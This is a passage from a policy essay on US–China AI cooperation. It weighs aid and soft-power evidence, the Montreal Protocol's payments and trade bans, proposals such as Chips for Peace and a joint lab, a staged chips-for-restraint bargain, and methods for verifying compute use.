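The method works only if a severe epidemic affects opinions of the United States solely through the aid. That is plausible but hard to prove, since the worst epidemics are concentrated in eastern and southern Africa, where people might like the United States for other reasons. For the same reason, aid probably explains only part of the 22-point gap that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, reported between average approval of the United States in PEPFAR countries (68 percent) and worldwide (46 percent).

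Vaccines provide a more direct test because researchers could follow individuals. For *Vaccine Diplomacy* (2023), Barham, Daly and colleagues repeatedly surveyed the same people in six Latin American countries during 2021. People who received a COVID-19 vaccine gained trust in the government of the country they thought had developed it, and the gain lasted. In a separate experiment, telling people which countries had supplied the most doses also raised trust in those governments. Trust seems to have risen mainly because people came to think better of the suppliers' motives.

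Aid does not always raise support for the country that gives it. In *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (2022), Blair, Marty and Roessler compared people living near aid projects in 38 African countries. American aid seemed to raise support for the United States, but Chinese aid did not raise support for China and may have lowered it.

Countries that share AI will probably receive less gratitude for it than they would for medicine. A patient knows that a treatment saved her life, but a farmer who gets better advice from a phone app may not know which country's model produced it. The source is especially easy to miss with open-weight models, since a local company can adapt one and sell it under its own name. Goldsmith and colleagues think aid works best when it is targeted, sustained, effective and visible. In January 2025 the United States froze most foreign aid, including its HIV program PEPFAR,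 and exempted HIV treatment only after some clinics had closed. A country that suddenly stops providing a benefit may lose some of the goodwill it gained.

Improving foreign public opinion also has a limited effect on policy. *In Search of Soft Power* (2012), an earlier study by Goldsmith and Horiuchi, examined opinions of American foreign policy in 58 countries in 2003. Public opinion had a large effect on whether governments sent troops to Iraq, but only a small effect on their votes at the United Nations and their policies towards the International Criminal Court. Opinion mattered most on issues the public cared about, and few voters are likely to care as much about technical rules for AI exports as they did about the Iraq war.

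These studies all examine what recipients think of the giver, and none measures what the giver's rivals think. If American medical AI made Kenyans like the United States more, the Chinese government might well see that as a loss of its own influence.

### Blocs or common ground

As designed, the current offers make it more likely that countries will form blocs. The United States wants to replace Chinese AI abroad and opposes global AI rules, while China has based its new organisation in Shanghai. A country whose hospitals, ministries and army all ran on one supplier's technology would have a strong reason to take that supplier's side in a dispute.

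Third countries have so far avoided choosing between the United States and China. Indonesia helped found the Shanghai organisation and still wants American chips, and European governments that complain about the kill switch continue to buy American models. This hedging loosens the blocs and gives these countries an interest in American and Chinese systems that work together. But it gives them little power to make Washington and Beijing agree, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI.

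The United States and China have cooperated on AI for developing countries at least once. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. That July, the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building. Neither resolution required anyone to spend money, and both predate Trump's return to office and his rejection of global AI rules. But neither country gave up any of its lead in AI by supporting them, and American export controls on China stayed in force throughout.

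A joint project on something like tuberculosis screening would be a modest next step. The United States and China could each supply a tested model, and local health ministries could use either or both. The project would help patients and let American and Chinese specialists compare ways of testing AI, with little military risk. It would not reduce the Chinese government's fear of losing the race to build frontier AI.

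## Agreements that combine sharing with restriction

An agreement can pay countries to join and restrict trade with those that stay out. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which set deadlines for phasing out chlorofluorocarbons and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, does both. Rich members pay poorer ones to comply, and no member may trade the chemicals with outsiders. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXI/1* recorded in 2009 that all 196 countries then eligible had ratified the protocol. Several proposals for AI use a similar combination, though in much less favourable circumstances.

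### How the payments and the trade ban worked together

The members created a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' extra cost of complying. *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026), by the protocol's expert panel, TEAP, lists factory conversions, patents and staff training among the costs the fund covers. No country provides more than 22 percent of the money. Poorer countries also got more time. They had to freeze their use of CFCs in 1999 and stop it by 2010, 14 years after rich countries.

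Under the trade rules in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. They also had to stop subsidising exports of equipment for making the chemicals, but they could still supply non-members with technology for recycling or replacing them. A non-member that proved it was meeting the limits could trade like a member, an exemption that American chip controls do not have.

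The payments offset the cost of joining, and the trade ban made staying out less attractive. Suppose giving up CFCs costs a country 10 and the fund pays it 10, so it breaks even by joining. If it could stay out and earn 5 by selling CFCs to members, the payment would not be enough to make it join. A trade ban removes the 5, and if it also cuts off imports worth 4, staying out leaves the country 4 worse off. The ban alone could fail, because without the payment joining would cost the country 10 and staying out only 4.

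India seems to have made a similar calculation. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the country had planned to expand CFC production and at first refused to join. It joined in 1992, when its potential export market was shrinking and the fund offered to help with the costs.

The Multilateral Fund gives its first three-year budget as $160 million, while TEAP gives $240 million. The difference is probably the extra $80 million that members had promised if more countries joined, with China and India mainly in mind. The three-year budget rose to $510 million for 1994–96, stayed between $450 million and $573 million until 2023, and reached $965 million for 2024–26.

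In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the next three years, only $360 million of it new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is the smallest new contribution since the first funding period. Experts had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), so the budget covers 41 to 57 percent of it. Countries that depend on payments from an AI agreement could face a similar shortfall once the donors feel safer.

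### Barrett's explanation, and why the case was easy

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) compares the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions. A treaty has to get countries to join, comply and substantially change their behaviour, and progress on one of these often makes another harder. For example, when the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, Canada and Japan demanded easier terms.

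Kyoto's penalties were also weak. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much was supposed to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the country had to consent to its limit for that period, so it could insist on a generous one and cancel the penalty. An AI agreement would have the same flaw if the punishment for an illegal training run were a promise to train less next year.

Members of the Montreal Protocol could punish non-members directly with a trade ban. If they had kept trading with non-members, CFC production could have moved to those countries, and members would have lost business without saving the ozone layer. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (2009), also by Barrett, adds that the payments made the threat of a ban fair, because poor countries did not have to pay to comply. Members never had to carry out the ban.

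Barrett thinks agreements between two parties are easier to enforce than global ones. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on steel that broke world trade rules. The European Union prepared tariffs on American goods such as Florida citrus fruit, and the United States dropped the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. A US–China deal on AI would have a similar advantage, because the United States could stop chip sales if China broke it, although Nvidia would lose revenue and probably object.

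In other ways the ozone problem was unusually easy. Ozone loss harms every country, mainly through skin cancer, and replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap. Since it began, the fund has approved $4.38 billion for projects in 144 countries, less than twice the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Nvidia made to China in one quarter of 2026. CFC manufacturers were also well placed to sell the substitutes. DuPont, the leading producer, had stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s but resumed in 1986, when governments were negotiating, so the prospect of a treaty helped create the substitutes. A country that gives up frontier AI, by contrast, cannot buy an equally useful substitute.

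CFCs also gave nobody a military advantage, so a country that complied was not in danger if another cheated for a few years. Some did cheat. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, were rising, and researchers later traced about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down and emissions fell. A secret AI training run, by contrast, leaves no chemical trace in the air. Satellites may detect the heat from a large data centre, but the heat does not show what the chips are computing.

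### Three designs for AI

The three proposals below differ in how much each side gives up and in what happens if one side breaks its word.

| Design | Who gives what | When | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Members regulate frontier AI and deny it to outsiders, and the leaders share benefits | No fixed timetable | Expulsion and loss of frontier chips and models |
| Joint laboratory | Both governments provide money, researchers and compute | Both get each new model together | No stated penalty |
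| Shared safety methods | Each side gives selected research | Whenever both see a benefit | Sharing stops, but each side keeps what it has learned |

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposes a club led by the United States and its democratic allies. Each member would first apply common safety standards to its own frontier developers, which it would identify through reports from large compute providers. The countries that gain most from AI would then share the benefits, especially with poorer members, which could choose among cheaper access to models, reserved computing power, training and cash. Members would also coordinate export controls and security to keep outsiders from building or stealing dangerous models.

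Inspectors, other members and national intelligence agencies would watch for violations. A country that broke the rules could lose its membership and its supply of frontier chips and software, but O'Keefe warns that it might keep any chips or weights it had already received. The proposal also relies on governments to police their own industries, which may be hard when the developer is a national champion or the government itself.

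The threat of expulsion would work well against a country that imports all its chips, but much less well against China, because members would first have to admit China and supply it with chips. O'Keefe leaves open whether to admit China, but says that its absence would seriously weaken the club if China manages to build an independent chip industry. Chips for Peace is therefore mainly a bargain with third countries, much like the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

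Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose that the two rivals share power. They argue that AI disarmament would mean giving up far more than nuclear disarmament, since the same models that strengthen an army could also cure diseases and create great wealth. They add that a model can be copied without taking it from anyone, and that if both countries always had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other.

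A promise to share models would not be believable, because each country could keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib instead propose merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, and putting both governments' AI investment into the new laboratory. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Each country would get roughly half of the compute for running models.

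That last step would require a very large American concession. Rhodium estimates that the United States has about six times as much AI compute as China. If the equal split covered all compute in both countries, the United States would have to give up about 42 percent of its share. China would contribute researchers and money but gain far more computing power than it gave up.

The joint laboratory also doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. A secret national project could use everything the laboratory discovered, add its own improvements and get ahead even with fewer staff. Goldstein and Salib rely on the joint laboratory having the best people and the most compute, and set no penalty for running a rival project. Both governments would still need to check for hidden data centres. And if the laboratory worked as well as Goldstein and Salib hope, it might speed up AI development and leave less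 time to make it safe.

Sharing only safety methods requires much less. Bucknall and colleagues, who favour joint work on verification and protocols, judge each area of research by whether it would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give the other side opportunities to do harm. A shared procedure for reporting incidents poses little risk of any of these. A joint computing cluster is riskier, since one side's engineers might install hidden access for their own government.

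Such an exchange needs little enforcement, because each country is safer when the other adopts good safety methods. For the same reason, Washington can't trade these methods for a limit on Chinese training. According to one study that Hatz reviews, a broad AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability between them requires in AI. Joint safety work could help the United States and China reach that understanding, though it would not bind either country.

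### A limit in exchange for chips, in stages

The Montreal fund pays for multi-year plans in installments. TEAP cites a rule for one set of plans that holds back 10 percent of the money for servicing refrigerators until the final year, so that countries still have a reason to finish. The United States could release chips to China in a similar way.

Suppose China agrees not to carry out any training run above a certain size for two years. Inspectors report every six months, and if China has complied, the United States releases a quarter of the promised chips. China loses 10 from each six months of restraint, and the United States gains 15. The United States loses 10 in security from each release of chips, and China gains 15. If both keep their word, each gains a net 5 every six months, or 20 over the two years.

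Washington is tempted to cheat after each six months of Chinese restraint, when it can save 10 by withholding the chips. Doing so ends the deal, and Washington loses its gain of 5 from every later stage. China is tempted to cheat during the six months, when it can save 10 by training in secret. If inspectors catch it, China loses that stage's chips and its gains from all later stages.

| Stage | Washington's net gain from withholding chips | China's saving from a secret run | China's loss if caught | Chance of detection needed to deter China |
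|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 25 | 40% |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 67% |

Both sides have more reason to cheat as the deal nears its end, because they have less left to lose. The deal could even fail before it starts. If China expects Washington to withhold the last tranche, it will not restrain itself in stage 4. Stage 3 then becomes the last stage that matters, and the same reasoning applies to it and every earlier stage.

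Washington could prevent this by leaving a deposit with a neutral party and forfeiting it if it withholds chips that China has earned. In the example, a deposit slightly above 10 would make cheating unprofitable at every stage. The size of the tranches determines how large the deposit has to be:

- With one delivery at the end, Washington could save 40 by cheating, so it would need to deposit more than 40.
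- With 20 small tranches, it could never save more than 2, so a deposit slightly above 2 would be enough.

Smaller tranches also protect China, which would have wasted restraint costing 2 instead of 40 if Washington broke its promise.

Small tranches do less to deter China from cheating in the final stage. In the last of 20 stages, China would save 2 by cheating and risk losing chips worth 3, so inspectors would still need a 67 percent chance of catching it. A Chinese deposit of 10 would help more. In the four-stage deal, it would lower the chance of detection needed in the final stage from 67 to 40 percent. Beijing might hesitate to leave the money abroad, since Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russia's reserves in 2022.

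The stages also can't usefully be shorter than the time inspectors need to detect a violation. If inspectors took six months to discover a secret training run, China would receive about six more monthly deliveries before Washington found out.

Washington could offer remote access to chips in American data centres instead of selling them. If China reached the final stage still expecting most of the benefit from all four tranches, it could lose up to 60 instead of 15 by being caught cheating, and a one-in-six chance of detection would deter it. But Washington could also cut off all access at once. That ability would increase its own temptation to cheat, so China should demand a larger deposit.

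The scheme fails if a single violation could decide the race. Suppose a secret run would give China an advantage worth another 20, even if inspectors later discovered it. China would then gain 30 by cheating. In stage 1, China would be indifferent between cheating and complying only if detection were certain, and in the later stages even certain detection would not deter it. Staged exchange therefore cannot solve the commitment problem by itself. It is better suited to a limit on one dangerous use of AI, or to a period when neither side is close to a decisive breakthrough.

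Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues for a deterrent that would continue after the last tranche. Each country would threaten to sabotage the other's AI facilities if the other seemed about to achieve dominance. The fear of sabotage might keep both sides to the agreement, but a false alarm could start a conflict.

### Why inspection can be the main obstacle

The example assumes that both governments will allow inspections. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Coe and Vaynman argue that governments often have good reason to refuse. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also learn how to attack it. In the 1990s, for example, United Nations inspectors in Iraq had to search sites guarded by Saddam Hussein's security services, and American intelligence used the inspections to spy on those services.

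Suppose any secret training run would take place in one of ten large Chinese data centres, and inspectors would detect it if they visited that centre. Four random visits per stage would give them a 40 percent chance of detecting it, which is enough for the first two stages of the deal, but the last stage would need seven. If Beijing believed that more than four visits would reveal too much about its defences and its companies' methods, the deal would fail even though both sides would gain from it. With the Chinese deposit of 10, however, four visits would be just enough in the last stage, so a financial penalty can replace some inspection.

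*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why some technologies make this problem worse. Arms control is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology is widespread in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors have to examine the technology closely because its uses look alike, and they have to do so in many places because it is widespread, so they will see many unrelated secrets.

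AI is close to that worst case. The same chips can be switched within hours from running a hospital's software to military planning. An agreement could avoid judging how chips are used by limiting only very large training runs, which need thousands of connected chips. That would reduce the number of sites to inspect, but it would leave many military uses of smaller models unrestricted.

### Ways to check computing power

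Inspectors would first need a list of chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity, recording every sale and auditing chips at random. An auditor could also send randomly chosen chips a cryptographic puzzle. If a chip didn't return the solution in time, it might be in use for an undeclared training run. The test would show the auditor whether the chip was in use without revealing anything about the model or the data.

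Random checks can detect cheating even when auditors test only a small share of chips. If a company secretly used 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, an auditor who tested 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them. But random checks can't detect chips that were never declared, such as smuggled ones, so an amnesty for those might have to come first.

Later work combines several methods so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) described six largely independent approaches. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI this way, but that engineers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the tools.

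Location checks are simpler. A server in a known place sends a message to a chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres. These checks can help catch smugglers, but they don't show what a chip is doing, and a slow network can make a nearby chip look distant.

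A limit on training also becomes harder to check as methods change. Much of the training of recent models consists of having them produce answers and rewarding the good ones. In a monitoring device's readings, producing those answers can look much like serving customers. As algorithms improve, a fixed limit on compute also allows more capable models every year. If developers needed half as much compute each year for the same result, a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> calculations today would take an eighth of that in three years. The two governments would have to keep negotiating lower limits.

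Beijing also has to trust the monitoring equipment. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after American lawmakers had called for location tracking in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors. Beijing would probably be just as suspicious of a monitoring device built only by Americans, and Washington would be equally wary of a Chinese one. Engineers from both countries could design the device together and publish the plans, and each government could then take apart randomly chosen copies before allowing any into its data centres.
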